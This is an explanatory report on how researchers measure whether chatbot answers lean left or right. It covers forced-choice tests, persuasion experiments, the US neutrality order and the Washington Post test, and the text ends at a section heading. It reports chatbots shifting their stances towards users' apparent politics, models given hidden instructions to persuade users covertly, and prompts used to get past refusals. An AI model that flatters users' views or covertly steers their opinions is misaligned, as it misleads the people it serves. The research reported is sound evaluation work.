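# Measuring whether a chatbot's answers lean left, lean right or show no clear lean

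## What political lean in an answer means and why it is measured

The lean of a chatbot's answer is the political side, if any, that the answer favours. Researchers, AI companies and governments have begun to measure it because people ask chatbots political questions and a single model answers millions of people. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Princeton-based Algorithms+Elections Project, collects surveys in which 8% to 40% of US adults said they had used AI for election information, depending on how the pollster asked.

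Suppose a user asks whether a country should keep the death penalty or abolish it. Here are three invented answers:

- "Abolish it. Courts have sentenced innocent people to death, and no appeal can undo an execution."
- "Keep it. Some murders are so cruel that no lesser sentence is just, and the victims' families have a right to see justice done."
- "Supporters argue that some murders deserve death and that executions may deter others. Opponents argue that courts convict innocent people and that the state should not kill. Much depends on how a person weighs these points."

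In American politics, the first answer leans left and the second leans right. The third has no clear lean, which means that a grader (the person or language model that labels or scores the answer) does not find enough evidence that it favours either side. This is a weaker claim than calling the answer neutral, which requires a neutral point, a standard against which to measure lean. For the death penalty, that standard could be equal space for both sides, the view of the average voter or the state of the evidence on deterrence. Some scholars doubt that a neutral account of a controversial topic is possible at all. Political positions are placed on an axis from left to right, but some fit it badly, such as a Catholic's opposition to both abortion and execution.

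If the third answer instead gave the opponents three arguments with statistics and the supporters only one, introduced with "some people claim", it would still state no opinion, but it would treat the two sides unequally. Subtle bias is unequal treatment through selection, wording, scrutiny or helpfulness, without a stated opinion. Some papers call it covert political bias. It may be invisible in any one answer, so evaluators also use paired prompts, which are two matched requests, one from or about each political side. An evaluator might ask for a speech against the death penalty and, in a separate conversation, for one in favour of it. If the first speech is rousing and the second opens with a warning about wrongful convictions, the model falls short on even-handedness, the degree to which it helps both sides of a pair equally well.

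The format of the test also matters. A forced-choice test is a questionnaire that makes the model agree, disagree or pick an option. In an open-ended test, the model answers in its own words and can qualify its answer or present several views. To sum up many answers, an evaluator can compute the net lean, which is the share labelled left minus the share labelled right. If graders label 30 of 100 answers left, 10 right and 60 without a clear lean, the net lean is 20 points to the left. This number is of little use unless graders tend to give the same answer the same label. Researchers call this agreement and often correct it for chance with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha.

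### Four measurements under one name

Researchers who report that a chatbot is biased may have measured the position it takes when a test forces a choice, the lean of what it writes without a forced choice, the lean that human readers say they see (perceived slant), or the change in readers' opinions. A result for one does not carry over to the others.

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 18 language models vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump in a simulated US presidential election, 100 times each, using a prompt designed to get past refusals. Sixteen of the models chose Biden every time, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. The researchers then had these three models talk with real voters. All three favoured Biden in the conversations too, but by different amounts, which the forced vote had not shown. Llama 3 favoured him the most and GPT-4 the least.

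The strongest lean did not have the strongest effect on every group of voters. On a 100-point scale of leaning between the candidates, Llama 3 moved Trump supporters less than one point towards Biden, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 moved them more than three. Some Trump supporters complained of an obvious left-wing stance and held their position more firmly afterwards. But Llama 3 moved undecided voters seven points, while GPT-4 had no significant effect on them.

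People's perception of a chatbot's slant can change even when its instructions stay the same. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic question with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue for the consensus among economists. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party. This warning made ChatGPT less persuasive.

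### Where a lean comes from

A model can acquire a lean at several stages. It first learns to predict text from a vast collection of writing. If that collection holds more text from one side, or better-argued text, the most likely continuation of a political sentence will tend to favour that side. Potter and colleagues mention this as one possible cause, arguing that modern web text is more liberal than older writing. Developers then tune the model on human feedback. People write sample answers or choose the better of two, and training moves the model towards what they prefer. Their politics can influence the result, and so can the company's guidelines for them. A lean can also come from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question, which a company can rewrite in minutes without retraining the model. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How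 latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, give the example of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which produced racist and antisemitic posts after a change in its instructions permitted "politically incorrect" claims.

Potter and colleagues compared three tuned models with their untuned base versions, which gives some direct evidence of how much each training stage contributes to a lean. Base Mixtral chose Biden in 47 of 100 votes, and the tuned version chose him in all 100. For Llama 3 the count rose from 85 to 100, and for Qwen it was 100 in both versions. Tuning also widened the gap in tone between answers about the two candidates' policies. Two of the three base models therefore already leaned toward Biden in the vote, and tuning added to the lean overall. The comparison covered only three pairs of models, all now old, and the researchers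 could not say which part of the tuning was responsible.

A user's chat history can also make answers lean. In the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 American ChatGPT users put the same election questions to their own accounts, twice with the memory of past chats on and twice with it off. Two language models graded every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without knowing which answers drew on memory. In these preliminary results, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) towards the user's own party. The slant was subtle, and the graders found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The differences seemed to lie in emphasis, with no substantial change in tone or sources.

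An evaluator who averaged those answers over equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could easily report no lean, since the two shifts are in opposite directions. This is one reason to record the direction of a lean as well as its amount. A company also needs to know the direction to correct a lean, because a correction the wrong way would make it worse. A regulator handling a complaint needs to know which side is at a disadvantage, and a user who knows this can discount what the chatbot writes or look up the other side's case.

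### What leaning chatbots do to opinions

The experiments on influence differ mainly in what the researchers told the model to do. Some left the model's lean unchanged, some instructed it to lean, and some instructed it to persuade. The largest effects come from the experiments that instructed the model to persuade, so it is a mistake to quote them as the effect of an ordinary lean.

Potter and colleagues ran an early experiment on models that lean politically but have not been told to persuade. During the 2024 campaign, they recruited 935 registered US voters. Of these, 695 had a five-exchange conversation with one of three models instructed to discuss the candidates' policies, and 240 wrote down their political thoughts instead. Among those who chatted, Biden's margin over Trump grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. That change compares the same people before and after the conversation, and it counts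 an undecided person who slightly favors one candidate as a full vote. Compared with the group that wrote down their thoughts, the effect was about two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers could not tell whether it came from the models' lean, the information they gave, or simply the experience of talking with a polite and well-informed partner.

Shu and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which 1,912 participants read summaries of two episodes in American history, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests for ethnic studies. Some read Wikipedia's text, some read a default GPT-4o summary written without political instructions, and others read a GPT-4o summary with a liberal or conservative framing. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely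 conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of the default summary 3.57, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. The summary with a liberal framing had twice that effect.

A tenth of a point is a small difference, and it can't be distinguished from noise when liberals, moderates and conservatives are analyzed separately. It is measured against Wikipedia, so anyone who thinks Wikipedia leans left would count the default summary's lean as larger. Still, nobody had asked GPT-4o to take a side, and there was no conversation in which it could have persuaded people with charm or flattery.

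In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) at the University of Washington used hidden instructions to create a liberal and a conservative version of GPT-3.5, a model that OpenAI used in ChatGPT. They kept a neutral version for comparison. 299 Democrats and Republicans, who did not know which version they had, used it to learn about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Democrats who used the conservative version had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift towards a conservative-backed policy, compared with Democrats who used the neutral one. In a second task, participants played a mayor dividing up a city budget. Democrats who consulted the conservative version moved 5.7 points of the budget out of education and put 5.5 more into veterans' services. Republicans who consulted the liberal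 version took 6.6 points from public safety and gave 5.0 to education.

There were exceptions. The conservative version did not move Republicans on conservative-backed topics, probably because they already agreed. On liberal-backed topics, the liberal version had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral version also moved members of both parties to the left. Yet the neutral version had declined to take a stance on 76% of the statements in the Political Compass Test, a well-known forced-choice questionnaire. A model can therefore appear centrist on such a test and still shift people's opinions when they ask it for information.

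In the study by Fisher and colleagues, participants who noticed the bias were swayed as much as those who did not. This seems to conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's result, which is stronger evidence on that point because they assigned warnings at random, while Fisher and colleagues could only observe who noticed the bias.

A chatbot's slant can shift people's attitudes even when they aren't seeking information. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote about social questions while an assistant offered slanted suggestions for completing their sentences. Their attitudes afterwards moved toward the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

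Models instructed to persuade shift opinions much more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. A conversation with the most persuasive off-the-shelf model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. One month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The most effective tactic was to fill the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

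All of those participants had agreed to discuss politics with a machine. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much a chatbot persuades people in everyday use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for their own purposes. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the conversation gave a natural opening. After eight weeks, this group's opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation would shift the result by 21 percentage points and the eight weeks of hidden argument by one, which is too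 small a shift to distinguish from zero.

The hidden argument failed mainly because its subject came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered the subject at all. But even users who received the argument moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained discussion.

It is uncertain how far this applies to a chatbot that merely leans. Such a chatbot has not been told to argue for a side, so it should persuade less on any one issue, but its lean may affect its answers on every political subject. Those answers are, however, a small part of what it writes. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and 5.75% touched on politics, policy or social issues. Together with the history experiment,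 this suggests that an ordinary lean has a small effect on each reader. That effect could still matter across a very large number of readers, and Velez and colleagues make this point about close elections. They also point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, where independent auditors can find it.

### The US order on ideological neutrality

The US government has gone further and made neutrality a condition for the large language models that federal agencies buy. Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, sets two principles for these models. Truth-seeking requires them to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate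 responses in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user has prompted those judgments or can readily see them. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its one example of such a dogma.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, followed with guidance to agencies on December 11, 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the two principles but leaves out the DEI example. It requires agencies to write the principles into new contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply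 the principles there too.

Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar technical summary, guides for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be a general email inbox. These requirements do not include a test for political lean. An agency that wants more assurance may ask for the results and methods of the vendor's own bias evaluations, and OMB gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example. In *Lawfare*, Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

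Both documents remain in force as of December 2026, and the guidance will lapse in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The Pentagon issued its own instructions on October 20, 2026. According to Harper, the instructions state that compliance is mandatory and provide template wording that each part of the department can adapt for its own tenders and contracts.

Neither the order nor OMB's guidance defines how to measure lean. They prescribe no questions, labels, neutral point or failing score. The order's ban also depends on the developer's intention, which no test of answers can establish, because a lean picked up from training data may produce the same text as one the developer added on purpose. Vendors who test for lean can choose their own method, so two vendors can both submit favourable results from tests that have almost nothing in common.

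## How the question and the allowed form of answer change the result

An evaluator testing how a chatbot leans on the death penalty can make it agree or disagree with a statement, limit its answer to 30 words, or set no length limit. The same chatbot can lean heavily left under one of these conditions and show no clear lean under another. The result also depends on which topics the evaluator picks and on any hints in the prompt about the user's politics.

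### How a forced-choice test turns answers into a score

Much of the research on political lean has relied on forced-choice tests, especially the Political Compass Test, a public website that dates from 2001. It presents 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. The website converts the answers into two scores between −10 and +10, one running from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

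The website keeps its scoring formula private, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it. They submitted 372 random sets of answers and fitted a formula to most of the coordinates that came back. On 50 sets that they had held back, its typical error was about 0.003 points. The formula is a plain sum:

coordinate = constant + w₁(a₁) + w₂(a₂) + … + w₆₂(a₆₂)

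Here aᵢ is the answer to proposition i, and wᵢ(aᵢ) is the weight of that answer on the axis. Of the propositions, 18 count towards the economic coordinate, 43 count towards the social one, and one counts towards neither. Changing one answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average and the social coordinate by 0.47.

With weights like these, a slight tendency can add up to a large score. For example, if the four answers to each economic proposition are evenly spaced around zero, a model that always picks the milder left-wing answer moves less than 0.2 points each time. After 18 propositions it is at about −3.3, a third of the way from the centre to the left edge. If a model has no preference and answers at random, its economic score varies between runs with a standard deviation of about two points, so a single run that ends at −2 is weak evidence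 of a lean.

In a forced-choice test, a chatbot must pick a side on every proposition, even if it would normally set out the arguments for and against, for example, regulating corporations. The score includes only the picks. Some chatbots refuse to answer, but evaluators can often get round this. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that most of their guardrails were easy to circumvent, except those of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.

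### How stable the scores are

In 2023, a paper that received wide press coverage used Political Compass questions and reported that ChatGPT had a liberal bias. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the paper had tested an older model instead of ChatGPT. They also found, as Willison recounts in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, that an open-ended question was far more likely to draw an unbiased answer. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* describes another flaw, which Colin Fraser discovered. The paper's prompt also asked the model how an average Democrat and an average Republican would answer. When Fraser reversed their order, the model's own "opinions" agreed with the Republican's most of the time.

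In 2024, Röttger and colleagues showed that such problems were not limited to one badly designed prompt. Changing the sentence that introduces the test's propositions significantly changed the models' answers and their place on the compass.

In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) made this variation part of the measurement. They also objected to the test itself because its makers have published little about how they developed and tried out the propositions, some of the wording is loaded, and one proposition is about astrology. They therefore added statements from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades, bringing the total to 89. GPT-4 wrote two more versions of each statement, one with the same meaning and one from the opposite political side. A model that agrees with both a statement and its opposite does not count as biased. The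 researchers introduced each version in ten ways, which gave 30 variants of each statement, and three runs on each of 11 models produced 88,110 answers. One introduction asked for a number on a scale. The other nine let the model answer in its own words, and a classifier labelled each answer as agreement, disagreement, neutral or unrelated.

For left-wing statements, the researchers subtracted the share of answers that disagree from the share that agree, leaving out unrelated answers. They did the same for right-wing statements, then combined the two:

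bias = (net agreement with the right − net agreement with the left) / 2

The result runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). If a model agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, its net agreement with the left is 0.4. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 40%, its net agreement with the right is −0.1, and its bias is −0.25. A model that agrees with every statement scores zero, which removes a common source of error in agree/disagree tests.

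Models tuned to follow instructions leaned left on this measure, but the scores often changed with the wording of the prompt. The Political Compass statements also exaggerated the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5, compared with the World Values Survey. A researcher who used only the compass could have identified the direction of a model's lean correctly but overestimated its size.

In September 2026, Debevc and colleagues took the same idea further by running the compass on eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They tested each model in 300 configurations, varying the language, the instructions, the framing, the answer format and the order of the options. Most models still landed on the libertarian left on average, but the instructions, language and answer format strongly influenced their exact positions. Letting a model reason in free text before it chose an option also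 shifted its coordinates systematically.

Debevc and colleagues also explain why a score near the centre is hard to interpret. They rearranged the answer options and averaged the results to cancel out any preference for a particular position or answer symbol. This is good practice, but it means that a model that guesses, or always picks the first option, scores at the centre. The smallest models scored near the centre, and the researchers warn against reading that as moderation, because those models may barely have responded to the content of the propositions. A model that always agrees also ignores the content, but its score can move towards an edge, depending on what the propositions say.

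The allowed form of answer can also determine whether there is any answer to measure. In October 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in hundreds of US midterm races, telling them to name one candidate and not to hedge. GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). GPT usually picked the Democrat even in heavily Republican districts, doing so in 57 of 67.

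Those percentages leave out refusals and votes for other candidates. In the main sample of 479 races, with three attempts at each, GPT picked a Democrat in 1,082 of 1,437 answers and refused 313 times, according to *AI也有政黨傾向？* by the Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026). Grok picked a Republican in 952 and refused 375 times. As shares of all answers, GPT's Democratic picks fall to 75% and Grok's Republican picks to 66%.

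The models could search the web during this test. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Because Convovo made both changes at once, it is unclear which one made Grok so much more reluctant. Both companies' consumer apps refused the original question. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Algorithms+Elections Project's audit supports that objection, since it found almost no outright voting recommendations in people's own accounts.

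### Whether forced choice creates the left lean

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) argues that the left lean in so many published tests may come from the format alone. Tam gave 84 prompts, most of them unfinished sentences such as "Abortion access in America should be...", to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The base version took sides, though not always the same one. It called abortion access "a right, not a privilege" and Medicare for All, a plan for public health insurance for everyone, "a disaster". The tuned version gave a neutral answer to every political prompt, typically by listing several perspectives.

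Tam also used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to train a classifier that tells Republican from Democratic text by the model's internal activity. On the 84 prompts, the tuned version's scores fell in a narrow band slightly on the Republican side, but its answers did not lean right. A measurable partisan signal inside a model therefore need not appear in what it writes.

Tam therefore distinguishes a model that favours liberal policies from one whose default picks happen to match the answers a test codes as liberal. A forced-choice test cannot show which kind a model is, because it does not allow the balanced answer the model would otherwise give. On this view, a left score and a balanced essay from the same model are both correct results, but only the essay resembles what users normally get.

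A model's liberal defaults become hard to distinguish from a liberal preference if its picks go left across many topics and wordings. Faulborn and colleagues reversed their statements so that a habit of agreeing could not produce a lean, and they still found one. The picks also matter to users who insist that the model choose. A model would pass an open-ended test if it always presented both sides when not asked to choose, even if it always chose the left-wing policy when a user wrote "just tell me which is better".

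Tam's explanation also implies that the lean should disappear when models can write freely, but it often does not. Most of the answers that Faulborn and colleagues collected were free text, although the models were reacting to a one-sided statement, which invites agreement or disagreement. The models that Potter and colleagues studied favoured Biden in ordinary conversation as well as in the forced vote. In research by Andrew Hall and coauthors, described by Stanford's business school, an Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and users saw the answer as left-leaning. When models were told to be neutral, users found their answers less biased and better.

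Tam's evidence comes from one small model that Meta last updated in 2024. It covers only stated positions, and an answer that lists several perspectives can still treat them unequally. For example, the tuned model's answer on federal diversity programs opens by describing what the programs are designed to promote, which some of their critics would not accept as a neutral start. Forced choice can exaggerate a lean or produce one where free answers show none, but it does not explain all the left lean researchers have found.

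### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 *The Washington Post* published a test that falls between the two formats. The newspaper asked six models 30 political questions written by researchers. The models answered in their own words, with a limit of 30 words per answer and personalisation turned off. A reporter read each answer and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. The newspaper also repeated the questions to check that the models answered consistently.

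The shares below come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, and the model versions come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

| Model | Left only | Both sides | Right only | Net lean, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 17% | 3% | 77 left |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 23% | 7% | 63 left |
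| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 47% | 3% | 47 left |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 57% | 0% | 43 left |
| Grok 4.3 (SpaceX) | 40% | 27% | 33% | 7 left |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 93% | 0% | 7 left |

GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans support. Arya leaned left too, although Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built the model on conservative principles.

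Grok and Gemini have the same net lean, but Gemini almost always gave both sides, while Grok usually gave one, and its left-wing and right-wing answers nearly cancelled out. On trans rights, for example, The Decoder reports that Grok took only the right-leaning position, which is also Elon Musk's. A user who asked only one question would notice a large difference between the models that the net figure doesn't show.

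A Google spokeswoman told the *Post* that Gemini is designed to give balanced answers that favour no ideology, which is what the test found. Anthropic's spokesman said the company trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints equally and tests it extensively for bias before every launch. That does not contradict the 43%, because the *Post* did not test for equal treatment. A model could give one-sided answers to short questions and still help a conservative and a liberal equally well when each asks for a speech.

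The word limit is the most obvious weakness of the test. Thirty words are enough for one short sentence from each side, and Gemini managed this in 28 of its 30 answers, but a model that mentioned both sides had almost no words left to explain either. The test therefore partly measured what each model prioritizes when it has very little space.

### Removing the conditions one at a time

An independent replication, posted online with its code and data, shows how much the *Post*'s result depended on such choices. It removed the *Post*'s conditions step by step for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Language models graded the answers, and one of them matched 178 of the *Post*'s 180 labels, so a difference in grading is unlikely to explain the changes in results.

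| Condition | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
|---|---|---|
| *Post*'s published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Same prompt, repeated | similar | 38.0% |
| No 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Removing the word limit more than halved Claude's left-only share and had a smaller effect on GPT-5.5's. The remaining instructions told the models to write at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person, not mention details of the prompt, and not give the essay a title. None of these is political, but removing them lowered GPT-5.5's left-only share by another 28 points. When the replicator tried the instructions separately, the ban on a title seemed to matter more than the reading level, perhaps because it used the word "essay" and many essays argue for one side. This is a guess, since the differences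 between single instructions were within the margin of error.

Neither the *Post*'s test nor the one without a system prompt matches how people normally use chatbots. Few people ask for 30 words at a ninth-grade level, but people do ask for short answers, so it is useful to know that the models tend to drop the right-wing argument first when space is tight. The Algorithms+Elections Project points out that commercial chatbots come with their own instructions and tools, which tests through a developer interface miss.

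In the last step, the replicator changed the questions instead of the prompt, keeping a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured its left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured its right-leaning answer. This was meant to keep questions the parties still dispute and remove those where one answer has little support even from the party on its side.

One of the *Post*'s questions was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The test treated "yes" as the right-leaning answer, although most Republicans disagree with it. A model that argued only against conquest therefore agreed with most of the right but was still labelled left-only. According to The Decoder, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the US economy, and this was scored as balance. Excluding a question like this corrects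 a mistake in the labels.

Other exclusions are harder to defend. The rule excludes a position that 29% of Republicans hold, but tens of millions of Americans may share it, and they might reasonably object if a chatbot never presented their reasons. Developers may also take the least care over balance on such minority views, and models' answers may be least balanced there. The 30% threshold is arbitrary, and a threshold of 20% or 40% would have produced a different set of questions and probably a different result.

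The exclusion appears to have removed the questions that produced most of the one-sided answers. The published percentages fit 150 answers per model before the exclusion and 95 after it, so if the replicator asked every question five times, the rule removed 11 of the 30 questions. GPT-5.5 would then have given only left-leaning arguments in 36 of the 55 excluded answers (65%), compared with 15 of the 95 that remained (16%). All 14 of Claude's left-only answers would have been among those excluded. Whether these answers reflect bias or bad labelling depends on the individual questions. An evaluator could settle much of this by publishing the results with and without the exclusion and checking, for each excluded question, whether people on the right recognise the "right-leaning" answer as theirs.

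GPT-5.5 still shows some left lean in the last row. It gave both sides in 81.1% of the remaining answers, and only right-leaning arguments in about 3%, a fifth of the share with only left-leaning arguments. A stricter rescoring of the same answers also found some preference for the left in most of them. The replication therefore undermines the claim that GPT-5.5 presents only the left's case four times out of five, but it still finds a smaller lean. For Claude, it found no one-sided answers on the questions where the parties clearly divide.

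### What the user reveals

The *Post* and its replicator put the same questions to every model and gave no hint of who was asking. Real users often hint at their politics through their choice of words, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants", and some mention their party or their opinion.

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) use the term "ideological mimicry" for a shift in a model's stance towards the position that the user's words suggest. They tested ten models on ten disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, with questions from national election surveys as the baseline. The models answered both on a five-point scale and in open text. When the researchers changed only the politically loaded terms in a question, the stance moved by 0.74 points on average. The change reversed the side that the model supported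 in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed models.

Premises had a larger effect. A question about immigration could mention pressure on public services or contributions to economic growth before asking about policy, and answers to such versions differed by 1.14 points on average. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that this is less clear evidence of mimicry. The two versions contain different claims, and a model may accept both without changing its view of the policy. The effect was particularly strong in open text, so question wording still affects the results when a model can write freely.

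The researchers also kept the question fixed and added a short biography of the user, using 2,700 combinations of ideology, race, gender, age and education. Every model with enough usable answers shifted left when the biography said the user was liberal, and every model shifted right when it said the user was conservative. Stated ideology had a much larger effect than any other trait.

Telling a model who the user is, as a biography of this kind does, differs from telling it what the user thinks about the issue. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, a study of sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to go along with the user's views. They wrote 450 short news items with evidence for both sides, such as one in which stricter air-quality rules bring more investment in renewable energy and higher costs for manufacturers.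 Each of 13 models commented on the items under four conditions: with no information about the user, with a political identity such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", with a first-person argument for one side, or with both an identity and an argument. Three language models scored every comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and the shift was the difference between a comment's score and the score of the comment written with no information about the user.

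Models' answers that shifted easily when the user stated an opinion did not necessarily shift when the user stated an identity, or vice versa, so testing one cue does not show how a model responds to the other. When a prompt included both cues, the shift was generally smaller than the two separate shifts added together. This may be because the cues carry much of the same information. For example, the label "conservative" adds little once a user has argued at length against regulation. The graders agreed closely on how the comments leaned without any cue but less well on the combined shift, so its exact size is uncertain.

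Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a political persona of their own through the system prompt. The persona changed a model's starting position but had limited effect on how far the user's identity or opinion then shifted it. A company that uses a system prompt to correct its chatbot's average lean may therefore do little to reduce the user's influence on the chatbot's answers.

These experiments probably overstate what happens in everyday use. Fu and colleagues asked for an opinion outright and described the user's politics in the system prompt, and few chats begin with either. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's audit, where people's real chat histories supplied the cues, answers moved only slightly towards the user's side. An intermediate case is a user who states a party or an opinion in the question itself. A test can cover this case by asking each question once in neutral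 terms and once in the words of each side, much as OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) does with emotionally charged prompts.

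## Sorting answers into left, right and no clear lean

A grader has to label each of the chatbot's answers, and the choice of labels can change the result as much as the choice of questions. Current schemes label openly partisan answers the same way, but they differ in how they label lopsided answers, compromises and refusals.

### How five schemes label the same answers

The simplest scheme has two labels, left and right. *The Washington Post* used three: left only, both and right only. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2025) had a language model label policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.

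Graded scales also record how strong a lean is. *IssueBench* (2025), a large set of realistic writing requests on political issues, uses a scale from 1 (the text only supports a policy) to 5 (the text only opposes it), with "refusal" as a separate label. Other scales run from left to right. To check their automated scores, Fu and colleagues asked people to rate answers from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right).

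Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, split the task into two steps. Graders first decide whether an answer is neutral. If it isn't, they label its direction as left, right or none/other.

The table shows how these schemes label five possible answers to the question of whether a country should keep or abolish the death penalty. Where a definition is ambiguous, the table gives the most likely labels.

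| Answer | Left or right | Left only, both or right only | Left, centrist or right | 1 (for abolition) to 5 (against) | Neutral? If not, which way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish it | Left | Left only | Left | 1 | No, left |
| An equal case for each side | Grader must guess | Both | Centrist | 3 | Yes |
| Three arguments with statistics for abolition, one vague argument against | Left | Both | Left or centrist | 2, 3 or no label | No, left |
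| Keep it, but only for terrorism and mass murder | Grader must guess | Both or right only | Centrist | 3 or 4 | No, none/other |
| A refusal to discuss it | Grader must guess | No label | Centrist | Refusal | No, none/other |

The lopsided answer is an example of subtle bias. Under the *Post*'s scheme, it gets the same label as the fair answer, because one vague sentence in favour of the death penalty is enough for "both". On the *IssueBench* scale, it may not fit any label. A text with a clear tendency cannot be a 3, but a 4 requires about 90% of the text to oppose the policy, and a 2 requires about 90% to support it. If a text gives 70% of its space to one side, the grader has to interpret one of these definitions loosely.

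A scale of this kind also measures support for a proposal rather than for a political side. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues used one in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), giving six models 77 writing tasks on each of 107 policy proposals before Sweden's September 2026 election. On average, Grok wrote against introducing a third legal gender and in favour of repealing the Gender Recognition Act. The scores have opposite signs, but both positions are conservative. An evaluator therefore has to mark each proposal as left or right before adding up the scores.

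Otherwise the total will mostly reflect a habit of agreeing. When requests were framed neutrally, none of the six models opposed any proposal in half or more of its texts. The wording may be partly responsible, since one "neutral" request asked for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. But the models in *MillStone* (2025), a test of how readily models change position after reading arguments, also favoured the "pro" side of most issues.

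Averaging can hide one-sided texts, as it did for Grok in the *Post*'s test. On the third legal gender, Grok wrote 12 texts mostly or entirely in favour, 37 mostly or entirely against, and 25 that were neutral or ambivalent, and it refused three times. Twenty of the texts contained only arguments against the proposal, and 11 contained only arguments for it. Bruinsma and colleagues scored the texts from +2 to −2, leaving out the refusals, and the average was −0.46, which looks like mild opposition.

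### Why a centrist opinion is still an opinion

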